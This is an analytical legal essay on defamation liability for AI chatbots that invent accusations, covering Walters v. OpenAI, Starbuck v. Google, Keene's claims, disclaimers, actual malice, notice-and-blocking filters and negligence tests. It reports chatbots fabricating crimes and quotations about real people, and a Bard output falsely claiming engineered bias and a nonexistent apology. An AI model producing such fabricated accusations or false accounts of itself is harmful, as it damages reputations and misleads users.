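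The ruling leaves open the possibility of a better negligence claim. A legal clinic that filed a brief in the case suggested requiring plaintiffs to identify a design choice that would have prevented the false output, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. Goldman also points out a problem with judging OpenAI by industry standards. OpenAI is large enough to help set those standards, so it will probably always meet them, while a smaller company with fewer resources may not.

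Other judges don't have to follow a trial court's decision, and Walters's case was unusually weak. He admitted he had suffered no harm, and Riehl, the only person who read the accusation in the chat, soon rejected it. Riehl's disbelief was less immediate than OpenAI suggested. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he knew straight away that something was wrong, but Walters quoted other parts, where Riehl called the output "very convincing" and said he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". Quinn Emanuel notes, however, that the reasonable-reader standard allows "time for reflection", so Riehl's brief suspicion wasn't enough for the claim to succeed. A plaintiff who hired an expert and had lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot would have a much stronger case.

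An English court might have stopped the case for a different reason. In England and Wales, under the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to the claimant's reputation. Inforrm, a media-law blog, notes that this would be hard to show when the statement's only reader did not believe it.

### Disclaimers

Throughout the chat, a line under the text box warned Riehl that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". OpenAI's terms of use contained a similar warning. Disclaimers like these give users the developer's aggregate knowledge that some outputs are false, but they don't identify which ones, since the same line appears under true and false answers.

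Cason relied on the disclaimers in holding that a reasonable reader would not have taken the accusation as fact. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI, welcomed this approach because it encourages developers to warn users and encourages journalists to check chatbot output. Google has also cited its warnings in defending itself against Robby Starbuck.

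In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that disclaimers don't prevent liability. A user who accepts a company's terms may give up some of their own rights, but not those of a stranger whom the chatbot defames. A newspaper that calls John Smith a child molester can't protect itself by adding that the report might be inaccurate. Someone who repeats a rumour can be liable even after calling it a rumour, and under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, even after saying that they don't believe it. American law does have narrow exceptions, such as one for warning a friend about a rumour that an employee is a thief, but Volokh argues that nobody would need them if admitting uncertainty were enough to avoid liability.

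He accepts that a label such as "fiction" can work, because readers of fiction don't expect facts. But chatbot companies promote their products as generally reliable, and few people would pay for a research assistant whose output was labeled fiction.

Volokh has the better argument about general disclaimers. Suppose an employer is choosing between two equally good applicants, and a chatbot's answer is that one of them embezzled money. If the employer knows that 2% of the chatbot's statements are false and has no other information, the accusation is 98% likely to be true. Even an employer who thought it only 50% likely would have good reason to hire the other applicant. An accurate disclaimer would therefore do almost nothing to protect the accused applicant.

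The outcome in *Walters* is easier to defend because Riehl also had much more specific warnings. ChatGPT first responded to the link by saying it couldn't open documents, and later gave a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, long before the lawsuit. He also had a copy of the real complaint. These facts gave him a strong reason to reject this particular summary, whereas the line under the text box applied to every output. A court that treated that general line as sufficient would go well beyond what the facts of *Walters* required. Goldman observes that if such disclaimers are always enough, lawsuits over hallucinations are pointless.

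General warnings may also lose their effect as models improve. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk* quotes OpenAI's warning, in its GPT-4 technical report, that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models. A user who has found fifty correct answers in a row will probably pay little attention to a disclaimer under the next one.

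In *Walters*, the two sides also drew opposite conclusions about fault from the same disclaimers. OpenAI argued that the warnings showed care and so ruled out recklessness. Walters argued that they were a confession, since OpenAI was constantly reminding people that its product made things up. Neither argument is convincing. A developer can warn people about a statement and still seriously doubt it, so a warning can't by itself disprove recklessness. But a general warning isn't evidence of serious doubt about any particular statement. If courts treated it as such evidence, developers would be safer not warning anyone.

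### The case for OpenAI's lack of actual malice

On actual malice, AEI reports Cason's finding that Walters had not shown how any OpenAI employee could have known that this output "would probably be false". Without such evidence, she held, he could not meet his burden. The argument for OpenAI has three premises:

1. Actual malice depends on the publisher's state of mind about the specific statement.
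2. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the accusation when ChatGPT produced it.
3. Knowing that a system sometimes makes errors is not the same as seriously doubting a specific statement.

There is good support for focusing on the specific statement. Kimrey and colleagues list it as a rule that a plaintiff must prove knowledge of falsity for each statement. But people often doubt a statement because of its source. If an informant invented nine of his last ten stories, a sensible editor will doubt the next one before hearing it. *St. Amant* allows for this by treating obvious reasons to distrust an informant as possible evidence of recklessness. Doubt about a source can therefore become doubt about each of its statements, but the strength of that doubt depends on how unreliable the source is. An editor has far more reason to doubt an informant who is wrong nine times in ten than one who is wrong one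 time in fifty.

Walters did not claim that any employee had seen the accusation before Riehl did, but he argued that this should not matter. OpenAI argued that a plaintiff who sues an organisation must identify the individuals in it who had actual malice. Walters replied that *Sullivan* required only that the people responsible for a publication have the necessary state of mind, and that in 1964 people handled everything a newspaper printed. He said OpenAI's argument would let a company escape liability for any lie, however damaging, by having a machine publish it without human involvement.

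This is a serious objection, and OpenAI did little to answer it. In a footnote, OpenAI said Walters was "highly unlikely" ever to prove actual malice, because the statements came from a computer. The Supreme Court accepted in *St. Amant* that some ignorant publishers would escape liability, but the publisher in that case had read out the accusation himself and had reasons to believe it, even though he did not know whether it was true. OpenAI, by contrast, did not know that the accusation existed.

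Walters could also have cited the Court's remark that a jury will rarely believe a publisher who claims good faith about a story he made up, since ChatGPT made up *Gottlieb v. Walters*. But the remark is about how to prove what a person was thinking, and no one at OpenAI invented the case.

Walters disputed the remaining premise, that a general tendency to err is not enough, by comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…." He added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth. OpenAI admitted that Altman had said this. Walters argued that a company whose chief executive distrusts its product is plainly aware that it is spreading falsehoods.

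The gossip can be liable under American law because, as Volokh explains, calling a story uncertain doesn't stop it from being defamatory. If the victim is a public figure, the gossip's own words help to prove that he seriously doubted the story. But he is talking about one story that he heard and chose to repeat. OpenAI was more like a talkative friend who admits that some of what he says will turn out to be wrong. Most people could truthfully say the same, and it would be odd to conclude that they seriously doubt everything they say.

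The comparison gets stronger as the friend gets less reliable. If he admitted that most of his stories about other people's crimes were false, he would be as bad as the gossip, and arguably worse. Altman's remark doesn't show that ChatGPT was that unreliable. He gave no error rate, and a person can trust a product less than everyone else does while still thinking it is usually right. Walters gave no figure for how often ChatGPT invented accusations.

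### An honest newspaper and a random accuser

Suppose a newspaper publishes 20,000 stories a year and knows that 1% of them contain errors. Its editor can consistently expect about 200 faulty stories a year while thinking that each story is 99% likely to be correct when it goes to print. In the preface paradox, a similar case from philosophy, an author believes every sentence in a book but still apologises in the preface for the mistakes it must contain.

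In *Garrison*, Brennan repeated the observation from *Sullivan* that "erroneous statement is inevitable in free debate". If knowing that they make errors in general were enough for actual malice, newspapers would lose the protection of *Sullivan*, and this newspaper would be better off not counting its mistakes. So the premise that a general tendency to err isn't enough is clearly right for this newspaper.

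Suppose a publisher's computer picks names from a telephone directory, assigns each a crime at random, and prints the results without anyone reading them. By luck, 1 in 500 of the accusations is true. The publisher doesn't know what the accusations are, or know for certain that any particular one is false. If OpenAI's argument worked for every publisher, this one would lack actual malice too.

A publisher who knows that each accusation his computer prints is 99.8% likely to be false surely has a high degree of awareness of probable falsity. It would be absurd to say he lacks it because he hasn't read the words "John Smith is an arsonist." Not having seen a statement therefore protects a publisher only if, given what he knows about its source, the statement is likely to be true. The claim that nobody at OpenAI knew about the accusation isn't enough without evidence of how reliable ChatGPT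 was.

When a publisher knows nothing about a statement except that it comes from a process with error rate r, the probability that the statement is false is simply r, so

p = r.

For the newspaper p is 0.01, and for the random accuser it is 0.998. A developer with a 2% error rate is much closer to the newspaper. Cason's wording fits both examples well, because the random accuser knows that each of his accusations is probably false, while nobody at the newspaper can tell that a particular story is.

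The difficulty is choosing which error rate to use. Suppose that 500 of the service's 1,000,000 daily statements accuse a named person of fraud, and that 300 of those accusations are false. The error rate is then 60% for fraud accusations, though it is 2% overall. A developer who knew only the 2% rate would have no particular reason to doubt a fraud accusation, but one who knew the 60% rate would know that any such accusation was more likely false than true, even if no employee had read it. Under the reasoning in *Garrison*, the second developer could have actual malice without knowing which 300 accusations were false.

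Walters might have done better with an argument of this kind. OpenAI knew that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't open links. A detailed summary of an unfamiliar linked document was therefore bound to be guesswork, and most such summaries were probably wrong. There would be exceptions, because the link might contain a revealing title or lead to a document in the training data. But if someone at OpenAI had known that ChatGPT often produced these summaries, and that they were usually false, they could have known that the one Riehl received was probably false too.

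Walters would still have needed a document or a witness to show that someone at OpenAI knew this before 3 May 2023. Evidence that the company should have found out would support only a negligence claim, unless its staff had deliberately avoided learning the truth.

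## How a complaint gives a developer knowledge of a specific falsehood

Mark Walters sued OpenAI without first telling the company about ChatGPT's false embezzlement story. If he had sent OpenAI a notice that the story was false, someone there would have learned of the accusation and could easily have checked it. If ChatGPT had then kept repeating the story, Walters could have pointed to people at the company who knew it was false.

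A complaint can be stronger evidence against a chatbot's developer than against a newspaper. American courts judge actual malice by the publisher's state of mind at the time of publication, so a letter that reaches an editor the day after a story runs usually doesn't show what the editor thought when printing it. But a chatbot composes a new answer for each user. If it repeats an accusation after the developer has received a complaint about it, that is a new publication, and the complaint can help show what the developer knew at the time.

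### Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal

Eugene Volokh bases a proposal on this in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. His example is a man he calls R.R., about whom a chatbot invented a federal prosecution and quotations from real publications. The proposal has four steps:

1. R.R. tells the company that the quotations don't appear in the publications the chatbot named, and that there is no record of any prosecution.
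2. An employee checks this, which should take little more than a search of a news database and the web.
3. If R.R. is right, the employee adds the allegation to a table of assertions that the chatbot must not make.
4. A filter compares each later answer with the table and deletes any barred assertion before the user sees it.

The company has to build the filter only once and doesn't have to retrain the model. Volokh says that if the company fails to act fairly promptly and the chatbot keeps making the claim, the company is acting with knowledge or recklessness. He also thinks reasonable steps to block the claim should be enough to protect the company from liability for knowing defamation.

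He compares the company to a reporter who phones R.R. before publishing and hears that the story is wrong. The reporter can't simply ignore that reply. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), a candidate for judge had given an Ohio newspaper tapes that might have cleared him, and nobody there listened to them. The US Supreme Court held that a jury could treat this "purposeful avoidance of the truth" as actual malice. Checking such replies takes newspapers a lot of time in total, but they are still legally expected to do it.

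American law can hold booksellers liable for a book they didn't write once they know, or have reason to know, that it is defamatory. A developer might therefore be liable for a chatbot's accusation even though no employee wrote it the way a reporter writes a story. Some courts have applied a similar rule to property owners. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court held that a tavern owner could be liable for leaving a defamatory message about a woman on the men's room wall after a bartender learned of it. Volokh acknowledges that an Ohio court rejected liability in a similar case in 1970. He argues that AI companies should be at least as liable as bookstores, because their own programs create the falsehoods and the companies can take steps to reduce them.

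The analogy works well for knowledge but less well for the remedy. A bookseller can remove the statement by taking the book off the shelf, and a tavern owner can remove it by painting over the wall. A developer has to recognise a statement that its model may word differently every time. Volokh concedes that a filter will miss some repetitions and block some harmless answers.

Suppose a chatbot has wrongly called a woman an embezzler. It gives 10,000 answers about her a month, and 500 of them would repeat the accusation. A filter that catches 95% of the repetitions and wrongly blocks 1% of the other answers would block 475 accusations and 95 harmless answers. Its precision would be about 83% (475/570), and 25 accusations would still get through. Most people would think the filter well worth using, especially if the chatbot can replace a blocked answer with a safer one.

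If a company says that even this is impossible, Volokh would make it prove that, and he doubts that a firm whose model does well on the bar exam could. That seems fair, since the company knows far more about its system than R.R. does. Courts would still face some hard technical questions. Volokh admits in the abstract of his published article that lay judges and juries may have to decide which designs are feasible, as they already do in cases about cars and medicines.

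The proposal works best when a chatbot has invented something. If a credible newspaper has accused R.R. of fraud and R.R. says the newspaper is wrong, Volokh doesn't think the AI company should have to investigate. Some recent complaints fall between these two cases. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes what Volokh counts as the eighth and ninth American suits over defamatory AI output. The plaintiffs claim that AI summaries overstated the allegations in published documents. An employee who received such a complaint would have to read the documents and judge whether the summary was fair, which takes longer than confirming that an article doesn't exist.

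A filter also protects people only on services the developer runs. A developer that has released a model for download can't add an entry to the table on somebody else's computer.

### The same claim, a different crime and a new model

R.R.'s complaint concerns an answer that the chatbot may never repeat word for word. It can still give the company knowledge about later answers, because different sentences can make the same claim. If the staff have established that R.R. did not plead guilty to a federal crime, they can infer that any sentence implying that R.R. did is false, even if the model hasn't written it yet.

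According to Bot Mutiny, James Keene says in his October 2026 amended complaint against Google that he complained to the company on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June. He says Google apologised privately and called the statements an unknown error. But he alleges that on 15 June 2026 an AI Overview again said he was serving a life sentence without parole, this time adding that he was in Butner, North Carolina. The new detail doesn't change what Google knew, because if its staff had established that Keene wasn't serving a life sentence, they also knew he wasn't serving one in Butner.

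However, they may not have known that the Overview would repeat the claim. A company that knows a claim is false and lets its system keep publishing it is hard to defend. A company that has installed a good filter knows only that a few repetitions will get through, not which answers will contain them, and this again looks like aggregate knowledge. It would be odd to call that company reckless about the truth when it has worked to suppress the falsehood. Volokh's "reasonable steps" rule is therefore sensible, though it brings an idea from negligence into a test that is supposed to depend on the publisher's actual state of mind.

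An accusation of a different crime is harder to judge. Keene alleges that on 8 July 2026 an Overview called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and he says that he never sold guns. A company could know that he wasn't serving a life sentence for murder without knowing whether he sold guns. Whether a complaint covers the new accusation depends on how broad a fact the staff checked. If the company has confirmed that a woman has no criminal record, it knows that any conviction its chatbot might invent for her is false, and it can bar them all with one entry. Keene can't get such a broad entry, because he did go to prison before he worked for the FBI. A filter that deleted every mention of crime from answers about him would also delete the true story that made him well known.

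Past errors can also make a new accusation doubtful even when no checked fact contradicts it. Suppose the staff ask the chatbot about a man, check ten separate accusations it makes, and find that all ten are false. If they began with no idea of the error rate, and treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the probability that the next accusation is false is

(10 + 1)/(10 + 2) ≈ 0.92.

This figure comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that the accusations are independent of each other. A developer that believed it would have good reason to think the eleventh accusation false before anybody read it. A letter listing ten false accusations is weaker evidence, because its writer had no reason to mention the true ones. The staff would need to draw their own sample, but asking a chatbot ten questions and spending an afternoon checking the answers is little work to ask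 after a serious complaint.

Replacing the model has a limited effect on what a developer knows from a complaint. Google released several new models between Keene's first complaint and the Butner output, so a different model may have produced that output. A new model may no longer make a particular mistake, and an error rate measured on the old model may no longer be accurate. But whether Keene is in prison for life doesn't depend on which model is running. The table of barred assertions is stored outside the model, so the company can keep using it after an upgrade. It can also test the new model on the old questions before release. A company that discarded the table during an upgrade would find it hard to argue that it no longer knew the assertions were false.

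### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google raises all of these problems. His complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), says he learned in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and cited articles that didn't exist. He posted about it on X that day, tagging Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him and asked for details. In February 2024 he posted again, and two days later Sonnenberg told him she had tried to help and had resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini, that month.

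Starbuck then wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. He is suing over 22 outputs that he dates between 14 August and 17 October, after both letters. Many concern sexual misconduct, including an alleged rape of a minor. Four place him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to the last, he shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google does not contend that any of this is true.

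On 24 July 2026, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) of the Delaware Superior Court refused Google's request to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's specific factual allegations are true and asks whether he could conceivably win. Adams wrote that success must be possible, not probable, and federal courts demand more. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), an interview with Volokh about the case, describes Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive. Starbuck hasn't yet had to prove anything, and if the case reaches trial he will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice.

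For the motion, both sides accepted that Starbuck is a public figure. When the defendant is an organisation, Delaware courts require the plaintiff to show that actual malice can be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. Courts have hardly begun to decide who those people are when no person wrote the statement. Google argued that letters to its lawyers don't show what its engineers knew. Adams replied that Starbuck didn't have to address his letters to the people responsible, although he must eventually prove that they had actual malice. She was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the outputs, since managing an AI system is a team effort.

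Google also objected that Starbuck hadn't said what was in the letters. Adams hadn't seen them, but she pointed out that Google could have produced its own copies. She described one way Starbuck might win, in which the letters identified the same 22 claims and reached the people responsible, who could have acted but did nothing.

This is possible only if the letters were unusually comprehensive. They came before all 22 outputs, so they could list those claims only if Google's AI had already made them. It may well have already made some of them, because it repeated the Capitol story several times in two weeks. The shooting story appeared more than two months after the second letter and may have been new. If it was, Starbuck would need a broader argument, for example that he had told Google he had no criminal convictions and that Google could have confirmed this. The dates also matter, because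 the first five outputs came two days after the second letter and the last came 66 days after it. If Google first heard of a claim in that letter, two days may have been too little time to check and block it, but 66 days was almost certainly enough.

The posts on X are weaker evidence. They concerned Bard's statements about Spencer, which Starbuck isn't suing over. Adams declined to disregard them, partly because Google had combined Bard with Gemini and the two might share a design. But a complaint made nearly two years earlier about one invented association with a white supremacist gave Google very little information about whether Starbuck shot somebody.

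Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If that were true, he wouldn't need the letters, because Google would have set out to defame him. Adams called the theory sensational, but she wouldn't rule out before seeing any evidence that the AI could examine its own design and report on it accurately.

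The admission is close to worthless as evidence of what Google intended. A model writes a likely continuation of the conversation, so after a series of accusations against its maker, it may well agree with them. It also does not ordinarily have access to its developers' plans. The complaint itself gives good reason to doubt the admission, because Bard also told Starbuck that Google had apologised to him, and he says it had not. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) called the chatbot's statements about its own legal responsibility "red herrings" soon after Starbuck sued. Volokh gave much more weight to the allegation that Google kept publishing falsehoods after its executives and lawyers knew about them, which he thought might be enough to show actual malice.

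Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams answered that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, including expert testimony and proof of which warnings the user saw, while she had no such evidence. She also found Starbuck's argument different because the plaintiff in *Walters* relied on OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT made things up, whereas Starbuck says he told Google about the problem before the outputs appeared. Her ruling is therefore compatible with the reasoning in *Walters* on aggregate knowledge. It establishes only that a plaintiff who alleges such notice deserves the chance to look for evidence, not that notice proves actual malice.

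Keene may have the better claim on this point, if his allegations are true. He says he told Google that the claim about a life sentence was false, that Google acknowledged the error, and that it published the claim again a year later. Part of his case has survived in federal court, where the pleading standard is stricter. Bot Mutiny reports that the court treats him as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice.

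Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company in *LTL LED v. Google*, may not have to prove that Google knew its AI Overview was false. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that a federal court held that Google had missed a key deadline and sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. Quinn Emanuel lists the case as pending and stresses that the Overview reached ordinary members of the public, who, unlike the journalist in *Walters*, had no particular reason to disbelieve it. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private figure, it will generally need to prove only negligence. A notice would still help, because ignoring a complaint is careless even if nobody at the company believed it. But Wolf River could also win by showing that Google should have found the error without a complaint, for instance by comparing the Overview with the sources it cited.

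### General and specific knowledge on other people's platforms

Long before chatbots existed, American courts heard cases against companies that knew only in general that wrongdoing was occurring. Most of those companies carried other people's goods or words, and they usually won.

The jeweller Tiffany sued eBay because people were selling counterfeit Tiffany silver there. Tiffany had bought samples in 2004 and 2005 and found about three-quarters were fake. The trial court thought the sampling was flawed but accepted that a substantial share of the listings were counterfeit. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a federal appeals court held that eBay wasn't liable for its sellers' trademark infringement, because liability required knowing which particular listings were infringing. When Tiffany reported a listing, eBay took it down. The court added that eBay could not escape liability by deliberately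 avoiding that knowledge.

The same court reached a similar result on copyright in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012). US law protects websites from damages for what users upload if the websites meet certain conditions, including removing infringing material once they know of it. YouTube's employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of its streams contained copyrighted material. The court held that this estimate wasn't enough to remove the protection, since a website can't take down a video without knowing which one it is. It sent the case back partly because some internal messages mentioned particular programmes, and YouTube later won.

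In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the terrorist group ISIS. The companies knew that ISIS supporters used their services. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not amount to helping with the attack, because the companies had treated ISIS like any other user and had no special connection to the attack.

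The Court went further in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices identifying subscribers' connections that people were using to share music illegally. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, though an appeals court later threw out the amount. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intends them to use its service to infringe. A plaintiff can show that intent by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Continuing to serve known infringers is not enough, so even a precise notice may have no effect.

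An AI developer could use these cases to argue that a general error rate, however high, is never knowledge of a particular falsehood. *Tiffany* is especially helpful because the court refused to infer specific knowledge even though Tiffany's evidence suggested that most of the listings were fake. For the random accuser, by contrast, knowing that each accusation was probably false seemed enough for actual malice. After *Cox*, the developer could add that it doesn't intend its models to defame anyone.

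### When the company's own system writes the words

The argument fails mainly because these cases are about helping someone else do wrong. The seller infringed Tiffany's trademark, and the question was when eBay should share the blame. Courts are understandably reluctant to hold a marketplace or an internet provider liable for what strangers do, and Tiffany could still sue the seller. When Gemini generates text accusing Starbuck of a shooting, no one else is the author. A user may have asked a leading question, but Starbuck says Google itself published the statement. The test of fault is then the one for publishers, under which awareness of probable falsity can be enough. A court does not need to borrow trademark law's stricter test of specific knowledge or copyright law's requirement of intent.

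Another reason to be lenient with hosts is that strict enforcement would hurt honest users. If eBay had removed every Tiffany listing, people selling genuine jewellery would have lost sales, and if Cox had disconnected every household it received a notice about, relatives and flatmates who had done nothing wrong would have lost their internet access. Blocking an AI model from repeating an invented criminal conviction doesn't deprive anyone of their business or internet access. A filter that was too broad would deprive some users of true information, but that is a much smaller harm.

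Hosts can comply with a complaint more easily than developers can. A copyright notice to YouTube identifies a video at a particular address, so YouTube can find and delete it. A developer can't remove a chatbot's accusation this way, because deleting one user's conversation doesn't stop the model from writing the same thing for the next user. This difficulty is a good reason to judge a developer's filter by what is reasonable, but it doesn't justify ignoring the complaint.

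American hosts have a stronger defence against defamation claims than any of these cases provides. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have read Section 230 to protect websites from liability for users' defamatory posts even after the victim complains. The court in *Zeran* feared that websites would otherwise delete anything that attracted a complaint, true or not. Volokh's proposal carries the same risk, since a politician with a real criminal conviction might ask a chatbot company to suppress it, and blocking the subject would be cheaper than checking. But Section 230 may not cover what a company's own model writes. The Hoover Institution interview examines why it offers no protection for AI-generated content. Volokh's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"* quotes Goldberg, a Harvard expert on tort law, who also thinks that AI companies are much more exposed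 than traditional platforms.

In Germany, a passive host is generally protected until someone notifies it of unlawful content. UTS (2026) reports that the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction against Google over AI Overviews that linked two local publishers to scams. One Overview cited a law firm's warning notice that was actually about another company. According to ASIS International, the publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter and Google had not corrected the statements. Google argued that the content wasn't its own, but the court held it directly responsible, unlike a passive host, because the Overviews did more than list links to other people's pages. The ruling is preliminary, and Google has said it will appeal. If it stands, a victim in Germany won't need to send a notice before a company becomes responsible for what its system writes, though a notice would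 still be the quickest way to tell the company which claim to block.

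## Fault for the error rate itself

People can't complain about a falsehood they haven't heard of. If a chatbot falsely tells a landlord that a prospective tenant has committed fraud, the tenant may learn only that the flat has gone to somebody else. By the time the tenant discovers why, it is too late for a notice to the developer to prevent the harm. Under other legal standards, courts judge the developer's earlier decision to release a system that makes errors at a certain rate, even if nobody at the developer knew about the particular statement.

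### The Hand formula

In most American states, a private plaintiff in a defamation case needs to prove only negligence. The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

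B < P × L.

If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the probability that it prevents the loss.

Take the service that makes a million statements a day, including 500 fraud accusations, of which 300 are false. Suppose its developer could add a step that looks for a source for each accusation and withholds the accusation if it finds none. The step costs 10 cents per accusation, catches 240 of the 300 false ones, and wrongly withholds 20 of the 200 true ones. Suppose also that a false accusation costs its victim $100 on average, because 1 reader in 100 acts on it and causes a $10,000 loss. Withholding a true accusation costs users $100 on average, since some of them will hire a fraudster. For each accusation checked,

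B = (500 × $0.10 + 20 × $100) / 500 = $4.10

P × L = (240 / 500) × $100 = $48.

The developer would be negligent to leave this step out. The dollar amounts are invented, but the result would change only if a false accusation cost its victim less than about $9 on average.

Checking the other 999,500 statements as well would cost almost $100,000 a day. If the check performed equally well on them, it would catch about 15,800 falsehoods, many of them as minor as a wrong graduation year, and would withhold about 98,000 true statements. A reasonable developer might therefore check only the accusations. This would lower its overall error rate only from 2% to about 1.98%, so the overall rate is a poor guide to negligence. A company that has taken every sensible precaution may still have a 2% error rate, twice that of a company that skipped a cheap check on its most damaging statements.

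The developer doesn't need to know which accusations are false, or even that 60% of them are, to be at fault. Ignorance of the rate is no defence if a reasonable company would have measured it. Judges usually ask jurors about reasonable care without giving them a formula, and nobody can price a reputation precisely. But the formula helps explain why Mark Walters's negligence claim failed, since he identified a danger but not a precaution that OpenAI should have taken.

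### Safer designs

American product liability law has a similar requirement. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. A plaintiff therefore has to show more than that the product can cause harm.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Eugene Volokh applied this idea to the chatbots of 2023. In many of his tests, most of the quotations the chatbots attributed to real people or publications were wrong. He suggested checking whether each quotation appeared in the training data. If that wasn't feasible, he said, the chatbot could stop using quotation marks outside fiction, because readers take them to mean the words are real.

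Volokh also asked ChatGPT for ten American law professors who had been convicted of crimes. It listed two, with a note that the first had faced allegations of plagiarism. When he asked for more detail, it produced an apology and a statement that there had been no such allegations. He reasoned that if a follow-up question could expose the error, the developer could have the software recheck an answer automatically whenever the answer seemed to accuse someone of misconduct. The proposal is sensible, but a model may also retract true statements when questioned. A court would need to know how often the recheck did that, because losing true statements is part of the burden of taking this precaution.

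Volokh also noticed that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed hate speech and self-harm but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. In a design case, a manufacturer's failure to consider a risk can count as evidence against it.

Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) developed the argument further in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, which a New York University legal clinic filed in *Walters* as a non-party. They supported neither Walters nor OpenAI. They proposed that courts borrow from product law to judge what a developer did before release. In Georgia, a plaintiff's alternative design must have been a "marketable reality and technologically feasible" when the company designed the product. Their examples of design measures include training on human feedback and having the model reason step by step before it answers.

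The brief compared the developer's role after release to that of an employer supervising an employee. A developer can filter answers, add instructions to users' prompts and cut off people who abuse the service, and failing to take such steps could be negligent. The brief acknowledged that it was unclear whether OpenAI could have prevented the output about Walters.

Musser and colleagues would give weight to what competitors do, which raises Eric Goldman's worry that the largest companies set the industry's standards. In 1932, Hand rejected a similar argument from tugboat owners, who said that most tugs carried no radio receivers. He held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available device. Custom may count for more in a defamation case in Georgia, which holds publishers to the standards of their profession.

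A plaintiff also has to show that the safer design would have prevented the statement about them. Suppose it would have prevented 40% of false accusations. Without further evidence, there is a 40% chance that it would have prevented the accusation against any particular victim. American plaintiffs usually have to prove that carelessness more likely than not caused their loss, so every victim would lose, even though the developer's carelessness caused 40% of the accusations. If the design would have prevented 60%, every victim could win, including the 40% it wouldn't have helped.

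Testing the exact prompt can give a better answer. If the released system produces the accusation with probability p₀ and the safer one with probability p₁, the chance that the safer design would have prevented it is

(p₀ − p₁) / p₀.

If the accusation appears in 50 of 1,000 runs on the released system and in 5 of 1,000 on the safer one, the safer system produces it 90% less often. A few runs aren't enough to estimate these rates. Walters and Frederick Riehl each re-entered the original prompts without seeing the error again, but an error that appears in 5% of runs will be absent from two attempts about 90% of the time.

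### When an error rate is reckless

In ordinary usage, and under the Model Penal Code, recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The size of the harm and the reason for taking the risk both matter. An engineer who opens a bridge knowing it has a 2% chance of collapsing is reckless. Actual malice in American defamation law is narrower, because it concerns only how much the publisher doubted the statement. A company that sells criminal background reports, knows that 2% of them are wrong and refuses to pay for a $1 check that would correct them may well be reckless in the ordinary sense. But it thinks each report is 98% likely to be right, which is hard to call serious doubt.

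A developer that knows 60% of all its system's statements are false is closer to the random accuser, but few companies would sell such a system as a source of facts. A more realistic danger is an overall error rate of 2% that hides a 60% rate for one kind of statement, as with the fraud accusations.

The developer could run ordinary audits for years, and measure its overall error rate accurately, without noticing that most of the fraud accusations were false. If staff draw 10,000 statements at random from the day's million, they should expect only about five fraud accusations. About three of those would be false, among about 200 errors of all kinds. The developer would have to sample accusations specifically. Checking 200 of them would show that 60% were false, give or take about 7 percentage points.

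Developers have some idea which categories to test, since models are more likely to guess about people who rarely appear in the training data. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) noted that ChatGPT could correctly describe the accusations against Richard Nixon. But its GPT-3.5 version falsely said that Mark Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he had written academic articles about them. Criminal records of little-known people are an obvious category to test separately. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but a lower average error rate can still hide a high rate in one category.

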